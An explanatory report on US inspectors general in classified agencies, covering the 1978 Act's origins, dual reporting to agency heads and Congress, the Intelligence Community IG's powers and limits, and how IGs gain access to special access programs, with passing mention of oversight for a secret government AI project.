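# Inspectors General as Informants to Congress inside Classified Agencies

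## What an inspector general does and why secrecy makes the office matter

An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates a government agency from within and reports both to its head and to Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research staff of Congress, counts 70 federal IGs established by statute in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*. They work in large departments, small boards and commissions, and intelligence agencies.

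At most agencies, the IG is one of several sources of oversight. If a veterans' hospital keeps patients waiting for months, the patients know it, a reporter can interview them, a member of Congress can visit, and a lawyer can sue. A secret program has few such witnesses. Congress votes the money for it, but most members cannot see what the money buys. The press depends on leaks, and a person whom the program harms may never find out, let alone prove it in court. The same would be true of a secret government project to build advanced AI.

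The President must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about secret work. But under the intelligence community's own directive, each agency determines which of its activities it has to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Legislators who rely on these notices know only what the agency chose to tell them, while an IG can read the agency's files and tell them what the agency left out.

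### Where the office came from

Before Congress created IGs, some agencies had their own audit and investigative units, which worked under the managers whose programs they checked. Early exceptions included the State Department's "IG and Comptroller", which Congress created in 1959, and an IG for the Department of Agriculture, which the Kennedy administration set up in 1962. The modern office began at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak audit units. A House committee recommended putting all those units under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress did this in 1976, created an IG for the new Department of Energy in 1977, and then passed the *Inspector General Act of 1978*, which is now in title 5 of the US Code. The Act covered twelve agencies, including Agriculture,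 Labor, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Veterans' Administration.

The Act is also often remembered as a response to Watergate, the political break-in and cover-up that drove President Nixon from office in 1974. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* reports that Judge Ana Reyes gave this account in a September 2025 ruling, saying that legislators were scrambling to win back public trust after the resignation. The two accounts are compatible, because Watergate helps explain why Congress wanted to watch the executive branch more closely, and the troubles at Health, Education, and Welfare explain the form that oversight took. The text of the Act fits the Health, Education, and Welfare account better, since its stated aims are economy, efficiency and the prevention of fraud, and the twelve agencies were mostly domestic ones with large budgets.

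None of the twelve was a secret agency. For the Department of Defense, Congress asked only that the Secretary submit semiannual reports until October 1982 and that a task force study the department's audit and investigative units. The Secretary could cut from the reports anything that might disclose an intelligence function if he gave the leaders of the relevant committees a general description of what he had cut. The task force could not study intelligence matters.

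The Department of Defense got a statutory inspector general (IG) in 1982. In 2010 Congress created the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), who oversees the programs under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who heads the US intelligence community. The IC IG replaced an IG who had a narrower remit and much less independence. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has an IG under a separate statute. Congress first designed the office of inspector general to catch waste in agencies whose work was largely public, and many of its later problems in secret agencies stem from that original design.

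### Audits, inspections and investigations

IGs do three kinds of work, and the Congressional Research Service illustrates them with one complaint, the long waits for care at veterans' hospitals.

- An audit examines how a program performs, usually across many sites. The IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs audited waiting times at several medical facilities across one regional network. Audits must meet standards that the government's chief auditor publishes, which demand the most evidence and documentation.
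- An inspection, also called an evaluation, takes a narrower subject, such as one facility or one part of a program. The same IG inspected access to care at a single hospital. The IGs' own council writes the standards for this work, and they are somewhat lighter.
- An investigation looks for misconduct by particular people. Here the IG looked into employees at one hospital who had allegedly manipulated waiting times to meet a target.

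The choice among an audit, an inspection and an investigation matters because an investigation is meant to determine whether somebody broke a rule. If a program is abusive but its staff did exactly what their superiors approved, an investigator may find nobody at fault, and only an audit or inspection would examine the program itself.

### What an inspector general can and cannot do

An IG's powers are broad on paper. Under section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an IG may see all records available to the agency that relate to its programs, regardless of other laws, unless Congress has passed a law that expressly names the IG and limits that access. An IG may subpoena documents from people and companies outside the federal government and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. An IG may also take sworn statements, hire staff, and go directly to the agency head. The IG's agents can carry guns,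 make arrests, and seek search warrants if the Attorney General authorizes it.

Section 406 lets inspectors general subpoena documents and objects, but it does not mention testimony. In 2018 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform approved a bill, the *IG Subpoena Authority Act*, to let them compel testimony too.

Neither the agency head nor the deputy may stop an IG from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, except in some national security matters, which are the ones a legislature can see least. Under section 408 of the same title of the U.S. Code, for instance, the Defense Department's IG works under the direction and control of the Secretary of Defense whenever an audit or investigation requires access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans.

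An IG makes findings and recommendations but cannot order a program to stop, punish anyone or change the law. Others decide whether to act on what the IG reports. When an IG has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a federal crime, section 404 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the IG to report it promptly to the Attorney General, whose department decides whether to prosecute. The agency head has six months to decide how to respond to the recommendations in an audit report, and twelve months from the report to complete the response. If management decides that no action is necessary, that decision counts as completion, so an agency can meet its legal duty by considering a recommendation and rejecting it.

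Congress deliberately gave inspectors general no power to halt programs. Section 422 of title 5 of the U.S. Code bars agency heads from giving an IG "program operating responsibilities". An IG who could halt a program would be helping to run it, and would eventually have to audit the results of that decision. Congress intended the 1978 reform to end this conflict of interest.

An inspector general cannot subpoena a federal agency. If an agency refuses to hand over records, the remedy in section 406 is to report the refusal to the agency head, who may well have ordered it.

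An ordinary IG's recommendations have force mostly because other people read them. Under the general rule, an IG must send each recommendation to the congressional committees with jurisdiction and post it on the office's website within three days. The Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit requirement to publish for the IGs of the CIA and the intelligence community, and no IG may publish what the law keeps secret. In practice, the only people outside the executive branch who read the findings of an IG in a secret agency are members of Congress with the right clearances. If the findings don't reach them, the agency can ignore the IG with little consequence.

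### Offices that resemble an inspector general

The office most similar to an IG's is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also audits federal programs but belongs to the legislative branch and works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, sets the standards that IGs must follow in their audits, and under the U.S. Code, IGs are to avoid duplicating GAO's work. A GAO auditor is an outsider at the agency, while an IG is there all year, knows the staff and hears the rumors. The IG's office is designed for that closeness, but it also creates a risk, because an IG who works beside the agency's managers every day has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

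A whistleblower is a person who reveals wrongdoing, usually an employee who came across it at work but has no power to investigate it. The 1978 Act allowed IGs to receive employees' complaints about lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or serious danger to the public. It forbade IGs to reveal an employee's name without consent unless the investigation made that unavoidable, and it forbade managers to retaliate unless the employee knew the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true. IGs depend heavily on whistleblowers because, in a program that few outsiders may enter, an employee's complaint may be the only sign that there is something to investigate.

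An agency's general counsel advises its leaders on what they may legally do. In a secret program, that advice can be the only basis for treating an activity as lawful, so an IG who relied on the same lawyer would be asking that lawyer to review their own opinion. IGs have had a right to independent legal counsel since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Outside auditors are private firms that the government hires. For example, the IG can do the required audit of an agency's annual financial statements or give it to an independent firm. Whoever signs the contract decides what the firm may examine, and the firm has no general duty to tell Congress about abuses.

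### Who may know a secret

US officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its release could do to national security. A person can see it only if they have a clearance at the right level and need to know it for their work.

A security clearance alone is not enough to see some secrets. A special access program is a classified program open only to people on a named list. Compartmented intelligence is restricted in a similar way. Officials divide it into compartments, often by source or method of collection, and each compartment requires its own approval. A person who has formal access to such a program or compartment is "read in." Someone with a top secret clearance who is not read in may not even know the program exists.

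Congress's two intelligence committees are the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. They were created in the 1970s, after the press exposed abuses by intelligence agencies that Congress had barely supervised.

Even these committees are not always told everything. A covert action is an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, and the President must approve each one in a formal finding. For the most sensitive covert actions, the President may notify only the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress gave presidents that option in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). After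 180 days, the President must open the finding to the full committees or explain why not. There is also a custom, with no basis in statute, of briefing only the four committee leaders on other sensitive intelligence work. The Congressional Research Service notes that observers described the early briefings of this kind as oral and often cursory.

The label officials give a program therefore determines how many legislators hear of it, and officials have later disagreed about the label. In 2009 Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that Dennis Blair, then DNI, had told the Senate committee that two of the most disputed programs after the attacks of September 2001 were not covert actions. These were the warrantless interceptions of the Terrorist Surveillance Program and the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Blair said that neither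 should therefore have gone to the Gang of Eight alone. If he was right, the full committees should have heard about both from the start.

### Who appoints the inspector general

The President appoints 35 of the 70 statutory IGs with the consent of the Senate, generally those in the large departments. Agency heads appoint their own IGs in the other 35 cases, mostly at smaller agencies. The law calls for all 70 to be chosen for integrity and professional ability, without regard to party.

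The President appoints the IGs of the CIA and the intelligence community. A 2014 law extended presidential appointment to the IGs of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. The directors of two other Defense Department agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, still choose their own IGs.

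As GAO's general counsel, Gary Kepplinger argued that an IG is more independent the further the appointing official is from the agency under audit. The objection is that Senate confirmation can make the post political and leave it empty for long stretches, during which an acting IG, a temporary head, runs the office. The Congressional Research Service reports persistently high vacancies in 2025 and 2026. Kepplinger's argument still looks right for secret agencies, since a confirmation hearing is a rare chance for outsiders to question the nominee in public. It is weaker for covert action, because the President personally approves the program, and an IG whom the President chose and can remove is not very distant from the person whose decision is under review.

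Anyone designing an inspector general's (IG's) office for a secret agency must first set its reporting lines to the agency head and to Congress. The IG then needs access to programs restricted to a few named people, a way to send complete warnings to the congressional committees, and protection from removal after sending them. President Trump removed 18 IGs early in his second term according to the Congressional Research Service, or 17 according to the CBS News article *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. Eight of them sued, and the judge found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

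## Setting up the two reporting lines: the agency head and Congress

Congress requires IGs to keep both the agency head and Congress informed, an arrangement called dual reporting. An agency head who alone received an IG's findings could ignore them, and an IG who reported only to Congress would duplicate the work of the Government Accountability Office. A dual-reporting statute must specify who appoints the IG, who supervises the IG and how closely, what Congress receives and by what date, and who handles the material before it reaches Congress. The statute for the IC IG, section 3033 of title 50, is a good model for a secret agency because Congress wrote it in 2010, after three decades of experience with other IGs.

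### Appointment and "general supervision"

The President appoints the IC IG under the usual rules, with Senate consent and without regard to party. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* also requires the nominee to meet the intelligence agencies' security standards, have worked in intelligence or national security, and have shown ability in a field such as law, accounting or investigations. The experience requirement favors people who may have spent their careers beside the officials they will investigate. The drafters presumably accepted this because a newcomer to secret work might need a long time to learn which records to ask for.

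The IC IG reports directly to the DNI and works under the DNI's "general supervision." Congress used the same words in 1978 for the IGs of ordinary agencies. The law does not define the phrase, so its meaning depends on the powers the DNI and the IC IG each hold.

The IC IG decides which inquiries are necessary, plans and conducts them independently, has a separate legal counsel, and makes the final decision on hiring for the office. The DNI sets the policies and budget that govern that hiring. The IC IG needs the DNI's concurrence before asking another federal, state or local agency for information, and depends on the DNI to discipline employees who refuse to cooperate. The DNI can also block an inquiry on national security grounds, but nothing in the statute lets the DNI rewrite a finding.

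The budget rules let the IC IG tell Congress when the DNI proposes too little money for the office. Each year the IC IG sends the DNI an estimate of what the office needs. The DNI proposes an amount, which may be lower, and must then send the intelligence and appropriations committees both figures, along with any comment from the IC IG on whether the proposed amount would substantially hamper the office. The DNI can still cut the request, but the committees will know and can restore the money.

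General supervision has also allowed agency heads to investigate their own IGs. The Department of Justice (1982) advised that an agency head may investigate allegations of misconduct against the agency's IG and may borrow investigators from another agency to do so. Since 2008, a committee of the IGs' own council has received such allegations, which makes it harder for an agency head to use them against an IG who is causing trouble.

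Courts have treated the IG as part of the agency. In *NASA v. FLRA* (1999), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that an investigator from NASA's IG office acted as a representative of NASA when he questioned an employee. This matters for dual reporting because being part of the agency places the IG in the executive branch, and the President's lawyers have long argued that an executive branch official cannot also answer to Congress.

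### One report on its way to the committees

The regular channel to Congress is the semiannual report. The one for October 2025 through March 2026 shows how it works.

The six-month reporting period ended on March 31, 2026. Christopher Fox, the IC IG, then had until April 30 to give his report to the DNI. He also had to give the head of any department the part that concerned that department. The DNI had 30 days after receiving the report to send it, with any comments, to the intelligence committees, so it had to reach them by May 30 at the latest. The committees that oversee a particular department were to receive the part about that department on the same day as the intelligence committees. The report for April through September follows the same steps, with October 31 as the IC IG's deadline and November 30 as the latest date for the report to reach the committees.

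According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), Congress added the defense appropriations subcommittees to the report's recipients in February 2026. The classified annex to the defense spending law requires the DNI to send them the report at the same time as the intelligence committees. The subcommittees help decide how much money the agencies get, so an agency that ignores a finding now has to explain itself to them as well.

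By law, the report must at a minimum list every audit, inspection, investigation and review by title or subject, describe significant problems and the recommendations for fixing them, and state which earlier recommendations the agencies have carried out. The IC IG must also certify whether the office had full and direct access to the information it needed. This certification is probably the most useful part for a committee, since it shows members whether they can rely on the rest. In this report, Fox's office disclosed substantive delays in getting information from intelligence agencies and from other IGs.

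The office now writes two complete reports, one classified and one public, instead of the single report with a classified annex that it used to publish. The public version often leaves out information and refers the reader to the classified one, for instance on staffing and the details of the delays.

The DNI forwards the report and has no statutory power to cut anything from it. This is stricter than the 1978 arrangement, which let the Secretary of Defense cut intelligence matters from his reports.

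If an abuse happened on October 1, 2025, and the IC IG learned of it at once, the semiannual report might not have brought it to the committees until May 30, 2026, eight months later. An abuse on March 31 could still have taken two months to reach them. The public waits a little longer. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Releases Its Semiannual Report* (2023) announced in December of that year a report on the months up to September 30. The semiannual report therefore suits slow-moving problems such as weak accounting and ignored recommendations. Particularly serious problems have a separate channel with a seven-day limit.

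The DNI must submit the findings of an audit or investigation if the chair, vice chair or ranking minority member of either intelligence committee requests them, so committee leaders don't have to wait for the semiannual report. Including each committee's senior minority member was sensible, because the chairs may have little wish to ask when the President's party controls both chambers.

### The Justice Department's objection of 1977

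Congress had first tried a more direct channel. Under the 1976 law for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the IG sent reports to the Secretary and to Congress without anyone's clearance. The Secretary received a copy in advance, but only to add comments. In February 1977, Representatives L. H. Fountain and Jack Brooks introduced H.R. 2819 to extend this model to eleven more departments and agencies.

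The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the bill was unconstitutional. Its acting head, John Harmon, set out the reasons in the Department of Justice's *Inspector General Legislation* (1977). His main argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution vests the executive power in the President, and that power includes general control over the officials who carry out the laws. Harmon relied here on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 Supreme Court decision about the President's power to fire officials.
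2. This control covers the entire executive branch and includes a right to coordinate and supervise what the branch tells Congress. For this he cited a 1963 decision of the Court of Claims.
3. An IG is an executive officer, because the bill puts the IG inside an agency, under the general supervision of its head.
4. The bill also obliges the IG to keep Congress fully informed, to hand over whatever documents Congress requests, and to send reports that nobody else in the executive branch has approved.
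5. The IG would therefore owe duties to two branches that could conflict, and neither the agency head nor the President could settle the conflict. This violates the separation of powers.

Harmon wrote that such an officer would be "neither fish nor fowl." He also objected that continuous supervision of agencies was not a proper job for a legislature, though he admitted that Congress had already passed many laws with similar requirements. He argued that the duty to hand over documents would leave no room for executive privilege, the President's claimed right to withhold some internal information from Congress. He added that requiring a President to explain to Congress why he had removed an IG would take away part of his exclusive power to remove subordinates.

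He proposed a fix for every defect except the first. He said the agency head should submit the reports and control their contents. He wanted the duty to report flagrant abuses to Congress within seven days either made subject to claims of privilege or eliminated. He also said the President should not have to give reasons for removing an inspector general.

Harmon's argument depends most on its second premise, which is the weakest of the five. *Myers* concerned who may fire an official, and the power to fire someone does not obviously include the power to edit their reports to the legislature. Reporting also gives an IG no control over the agency's programs, which its managers continue to run. Harmon's objection is stronger when an IG uses executive powers, such as issuing subpoenas to private companies, or holds evidence for a prosecution that premature disclosure could ruin.

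The Justice Department's prosecutors liked the bill. John Keeney, the acting head of the Criminal Division, testified in June 1978 that investigators from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) usually joined a fraud case only after specific allegations had surfaced, and that an IG could find the fraud in the first place (U.S. Senate, 1978). He left the constitutional question to the Office of Legal Counsel. His concern about reporting was practical. An early release could damage an open investigation, but he was satisfied that the reports could describe such cases in general terms. However, every executive officer whose agency the Act would cover had opposed it, according to Senate Judiciary Committee testimony by Light (2015), a scholar of government reform.

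The Congressional Research Service's *Review of Department of Justice Memorandum on the Constitutional Issues* (1977) examined Harmon's arguments. Congress responded with the Inspector General Act of 1978, which passed the House 388 to 6 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to The Dispatch's *The Inspectors General Problem*. President Carter signed it, although his Justice Department had called the idea invalid.

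Congress rejected Harmon's principle but accepted part of his remedy. It kept the duty to inform both the agency head and Congress, the ban on considering party, and the notice of reasons for a removal, but gave up the IG's direct channel to Congress. The IG would send the semiannual report to the agency head, who had to forward it within 30 days and could add comments but not change the text. The head would also forward reports of flagrant problems, within seven days. The Act also left out the 1976 law's requirement that the IG give either House any document it requested.

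The Department of Justice (1989) later relied on that omission when it advised that the Act does not require IGs to give Congress confidential information about open criminal investigations, and that IGs must refuse such requests except in extraordinary circumstances. An agency's defenders could therefore keep a matter from a committee for as long as a criminal case stayed open. A statute creating a new IG office should state what Congress receives while a criminal case is open, because an omission leaves that decision to the executive's lawyers.

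Some IGs also worry about pressure from Congress. Huppee, in a law journal article, cites Brian Miller, a former IG of the General Services Administration, who argued in 2018 that IGs must be independent of Congress as well and sometimes have to refuse its requests. A committee that could order investigations of its opponents would soon destroy the agency's willingness to cooperate. The 1978 route through the agency head gives some protection against this, but it causes a delay and lets the head see every report early.

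### Why CIA and then the whole intelligence community got their own

For a decade after 1978, the CIA kept an internal IG whom its Director chose. The Iran-Contra affair discredited that arrangement. Reagan administration officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, to whom Congress had barred military aid. In 1987 the congressional committees that investigated the affair found that the CIA's IG had missed key facts that other investigators uncovered, and recommended an independent IG confirmed by the Senate. Congress created the post in 1989.

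The 1989 statute follows the pattern of the 1978 statute, with changes to protect secrecy. The President appoints the IG, the CIA Director supervises the IG, and the reports go to the intelligence committees instead of the many committees that oversee an ordinary department. The reports were originally due on January 31 and July 31, unlike those of other IGs. In 2013 Congress moved the dates to October 31 and April 30, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, so the committees can now compare CIA's report with the others for the same months.

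An IG for one agency cannot investigate a program's work at another agency. This became a serious problem after 2001, when secret programs often involved several agencies. When Congress wanted a full account in 2008 of the warrantless surveillance that President George W. Bush had authorized after the September 11 attacks, it had to order the IG of each agency involved to review that agency's part. Five of the IGs published a joint summary the next year. The DNI's office had an IG, but that IG could examine only that office.

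Bills to create an IG for the whole intelligence community were before Congress in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). A law creating the office passed in October 2010. It replaced the IG of the DNI's office with the IC IG, who has authority over every program within the DNI's responsibility, whichever agency runs it.

The four main offices for secret work now look much alike. All four IGs deliver their semiannual reports by April 30 and October 31.

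| Inspector general | Since | Appointed by | Under the general supervision of | Semiannual report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 1982 | President, with Senate consent | Secretary of Defense | The Secretary, then within 30 days the armed services committees, each chamber's government oversight committee and others with jurisdiction |
| CIA | 1989 | President, with Senate consent | CIA Director | The Director, then within 30 days the intelligence committees |
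| National Security Agency (NSA) | 2014, as a presidential appointee | President, with Senate consent | NSA Director | The Director, then within 30 days the committees with jurisdiction, chiefly intelligence and armed services |
| Intelligence community | 2010 | President, with Senate consent | DNI | The DNI, then within 30 days the intelligence committees and, since February 2026, the defense appropriations subcommittees |

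The IGs' jurisdictions overlap. NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so a single NSA program can fall under three of these IGs. An employee with a complaint can therefore go to more than one office, but each office can assume another is handling the matter.

### What the IC IG covers and what it lacks

The IC IG's jurisdiction covers 18 intelligence agencies and offices, called elements, with about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel and roughly $100 billion in programs and activities. The IC IG has a mandate to examine only what falls within the DNI's responsibility. An intelligence agency's other activities fall only to its own IG or its department's IG.

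The office's workload is small compared with those figures. In the six months to March 2026, its hotline received 1,177 new contacts. Staff treated 318 of them as complaints, and the office referred 134 matters to partner offices. Seven people submitted an urgent concern, the category of serious wrongdoing that an employee may report to Congress through an IG. The office completed 11 investigations and substantiated the allegations in two, one of which involved a contractor who had helped others obtain project management certificates by fraud. It also issued 30 recommendations, and 84, old and new, were still open at the end of March.

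Congress sets much of the office's agenda. It had ordered three of the five audits and inspections that the office completed in those months, including the yearly audit of the DNI's accounts, in which an outside accounting firm could not find enough evidence to give an opinion. Of the 12 projects under way, Congress had ordered five and the office had chosen six, including an inspection of a "sensitive" program about which the public report gives no details. Each mandatory audit leaves the office fewer staff to review programs that nobody in Congress knows enough about to ask about. The drafters of a mandate can limit this loss by including money for the work.

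The IC IG can take sworn statements and issue subpoenas as other IGs do, but its investigators have no explicit authority to execute warrants, make arrests or carry firearms. In the 2026 report, Fox asked Congress for these powers and for access to police databases, arguing that his office could not otherwise run timely and independent criminal investigations. This gap matters less for an office whose main value is to inform Congress than for one that mainly pursues fraud, because a committee can act on a report without an arrest. But it makes the IC IG depend on the Justice Department in any criminal case, and the President appoints the head of that department too.

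The IC IG's position among the other IGs is the weaker point. The IC IG chairs the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, which brings together the 12 IGs who oversee the 18 elements. The chair can convene the members and share information with them, but by statute the Forum has no administrative authority over them. If the IC IG and another IG both have a claim to a case, they are to decide between themselves who takes it, and they may ask the Forum for help. If they cannot agree, they must refer the question to the DNI and the head of the department concerned, so the officials whose programs are under suspicion may choose the investigator.

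The Forum has not managed to pool complaints either. A 2019 law required the IC IG to set up a system for seeing every whistleblower complaint made to another intelligence IG about programs under the DNI. Thomas Monheim, then the IC IG, issued the first guidance in July 2023. By 2026 the system still consisted of reports that staff compiled by hand from the few participating offices. If employees at three agencies each complained about their own part of a joint program, nobody might notice that the complaints were related.

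The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) has asked Congress for limited powers to issue binding procedures for overlapping cases, set deadlines for sharing finished work, and name a lead office when several have jurisdiction. The Defense Department's IG already has comparable authority over the smaller IG offices inside that department. The request is reasonable on deadlines and notice. The power to name a lead office is riskier, because a President who installed a compliant IC IG could steer awkward cases to that person. Letting any IG with jurisdiction keep a parallel inquiry open would reduce the risk but bring back some of the duplication the rule was meant to prevent.

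### Reports that go straight to the committees

In five situations the IC IG must skip the DNI and immediately notify the intelligence committees, with a report. Under the U.S. Code they are:

- The IC IG cannot resolve a difference with the DNI that affects the IC IG's duties.
- An inquiry focuses on a current or former senior intelligence official, such as the head of an element or anyone whom the President or the DNI appointed to a post there.
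- The IC IG has to report possible criminal conduct by such an official to the Justice Department.
- The Justice Department tells the IC IG whether it will prosecute such an official.
- The IC IG has tried every alternative and still cannot get significant documents.

CIA's statute gives its IG a similar duty. No one in the executive branch clears these reports, an arrangement Harmon had called unconstitutional in 1977. Congress restored the direct channel for the cases in which the agency head is most likely to have a personal stake. The DNI is a presidential appointee, so the IG reports an inquiry into the DNI to the committees without going through the DNI.

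The first situation is the broadest. The IC IG alone judges whether a difference remains unresolved and needs nobody's permission to say so. A DNI creates such a difference by holding back a report or by reading the law more narrowly than the IC IG does.

The list still has gaps. It covers current and former intelligence agency officials, so an inquiry focused on a member of the White House staff doesn't trigger it. It also centers on individuals, so a finding that an entire program was abusive would go through the DNI's office as usual unless the inquiry focused on a senior official or led to a dispute with the DNI. A drafter could close this second gap by adding any finding that a program itself breaks the law.

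The rule on missing documents is the hardest to use. The IC IG must first exhaust "all possible alternatives," and an agency can delay that for months by answering each request slowly and politely. The IC IG also has to know that the documents exist.

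## Getting access to special access programs and compartmented intelligence

An IG has the legal right to see everything but may not be on the list of people who know of a special access program or intelligence compartment. Somebody has to tell the IG that it exists, put the IG's staff on its list and let them open its files.

### What the law promises

Under section 3033 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the IC IG "shall have direct access to all records" that relate to the programs the office oversees. A record's classification or compartmentation "shall not, in and of itself," justify withholding it. The IC IG also has the right to interview employees of the intelligence agencies and their contractors, and an employee who won't cooperate can lose their job.

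Under the words "in and of itself", an official could still deny access by citing the compartment together with some other reason. The clause also has no language giving it priority over other confidentiality laws. Congress has amended section 3033 in nine later laws, but the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show no change to this clause.

Section 406 of title 5 gives the Defense Department's IG a right of access to all of the department's records, but section 408 gives the Secretary control over IG work involving operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations related to national security, and any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Most special access programs probably fall into at least one of these categories.

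An older Department of Defense regulation stated that the IG "shall conduct oversight of DoD SAPs" (special access programs). The department's Office of Inspector General has evaluated whether security inspections at contractors in these programs protected the contractors' facilities, information and technology. The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* recounts that the report was classified and that the public knew only its title until August 2019, when the department released a redacted copy to a requester. The evaluation shows that the IG's staff can get access to these programs. But it examined how well the programs keep their secrets, which their managers also want to know, so it is poor evidence that the staff can get access to a program whose managers have something to hide.

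### Which members of Congress hear of a program

An IG who finds an abuse in a secret program can report it only to legislators who are allowed to know about the program. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, determines who they are for Defense Department programs. The Secretary of Defense must report each special access program to the defense committees every year, with a short description, its milestones and its costs. The Secretary must also notify the committees at least 30 days before a new program starts.

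The Secretary can waive the reporting rules case by case if including the information would harm national security. The Secretary must then give the information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. Section 119 counts the armed services committee, the appropriations committee and the defense appropriations subcommittee of each chamber, so at most twelve legislators learn of a waived program this way. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) also allows access for the committees' staff directors, one security manager per committee, and the leaders of the intelligence committees if the program is in their jurisdiction. Any other legislator needs the approval of the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary.

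Section 119 doesn't mention IGs, so a waiver doesn't reduce the IG's rights, but it also doesn't notify the IG that the program exists.

Similar laws cover other secret programs:

| Kind of program | Who in Congress normally hears of it | Who hears of it after a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department special access programs | Defense committees | Chair and ranking member of each |
| Defense Department programs under "alternative compensatory control measures," a lighter set of restrictions | Defense committees | Chair and ranking member of each |
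| Special access programs of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons | Defense committees | Chair and ranking member of each |
| Programs that no other reporting law covers | The four party leaders of the House and Senate | The law provides no waiver |

The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, in the last row, dates from 2022 and covers any similarly sensitive program anywhere in the government, including one that the President orders. The agency may not spend money on the program until the agency's head has briefed the four leaders. That is a strong control on spending, but party leaders have little time to supervise a program, and the section gives no role to an IG. A state AGI project that a President placed in a new office outside the existing departments could fall into this category,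 and the new office might have no IG.

Congress has protected its own access better than that of the IGs. Since 2021, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* has barred the Secretary of Defense and the DNI from taking any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs in their jurisdiction. A drafter could extend this protection to the IG by copying the provision and adding the IG to it.

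### How an inspector general gets onto the list

A central office keeps the Defense Department's register of who may enter which special access program. Its director reports to the Deputy Secretary and also keeps the records of what Congress has received, under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024). The companion instruction sets out how the department reads someone in:

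1. A person already read in to the same program nominates the candidate and vouches for the candidate's need to know.
2. Security staff check the candidate's clearance and background investigation. The candidate must also be open to a random polygraph test.
3. An approving official accepts or refuses the request. For the more tightly held class of programs, that official can be the program's own manager.
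4. The candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement.

This procedure makes sense for an engineer joining a project, but not for an investigator. The first step requires a sponsor among the people whose work the IG wants to examine, and the third may let the program's manager choose who audits it. The instruction applies these rules to the IG's office, and its table of approving officials has no separate line for an IG.

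An IG can bypass a program's manager and ask the director of the central office, who may approve access to any of the department's programs unless the Secretary or the Deputy has expressly reserved the decision. The Department of Defense also lets the director propose, once a year, a list of posts whose holders get access to the whole suite of programs. A statute that put the IG and a few senior investigators on that list would remove the need for a sponsor. The statute should also cover the lower levels of each program. Access to a program normally includes the parts beneath it, but the director can make exceptions, so an IG could be read in to a program and still lack access to the part they need.

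An IG might learn of an unknown program by searching the register, if the office has access to it, or by tracing money that the ordinary accounts don't explain. A committee chair who knows of a waived program could ask the IG to examine it, or another IG may come across it in a joint case. The most likely source is an employee, and the law offers some help. Under a 1996 provision in the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*, the nondisclosure agreements it governs may not bar disclosures to Congress, or disclosures to an authorized official that are "deemed essential to reporting a violation" of US law. An employee may still wonder whether an IG who isn't read in to the program is an authorized official. A new statute would be safest if it named the IG as an authorized official for every program in the agency, whether or not the IG is on its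 access list.

If nobody tells the IG about a program, the office opens no inquiry and requests no access, so there is no refusal to show that anything was withheld. The office can then certify in good faith that it had full access, since the certificate covers only what the IG knew to ask for. *Inspector General for Agency*, the U.S. Code section on the CIA's IG, requires the same kind of certificate, with the same limitation. Committee leaders who know of a waived program should therefore ask the IG directly whether the office knows of it too.

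### When the agency head forbids an inquiry

Three officials can openly stop an IG's inquiry. The DNI may prohibit the IC IG from starting, carrying out or finishing any inquiry if the DNI determines that this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests." Within seven days the DNI must send the intelligence committees a classified statement of the reasons. The DNI notifies the IC IG at the same time and provides as much of the statement as the protection of sources and methods allows. The IC IG may send the committees comments on the statement, possibly without having been able to read all of it. The CIA Director has the same power over the CIA's IG, with the same seven-day deadline.

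If the Secretary of Defense blocks an audit or investigation in one of the sensitive areas, the department's IG has 30 days to tell the committees, and the Secretary then has another 30 to send them the reasons. This is slower, but the notice comes from the person with the strongest motive to send it. It doesn't depend on a Secretary who may prefer not to call an instruction to the IG a prohibition.

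The public does not know how often these three officials have used the power. The notices are classified, and section 3033 requires no public count of them. The public semiannual report that the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community issued for the six months to March 2026 has no heading for prohibitions, but that is little evidence of whether any were issued. The Attorney General has a similar power over the Justice Department's IG. Janet Reno used it in January 1998 to hold back the IG's finished report on allegations about the CIA, the Nicaraguan contras and crack cocaine, citing law enforcement concerns. The department published the report that July.

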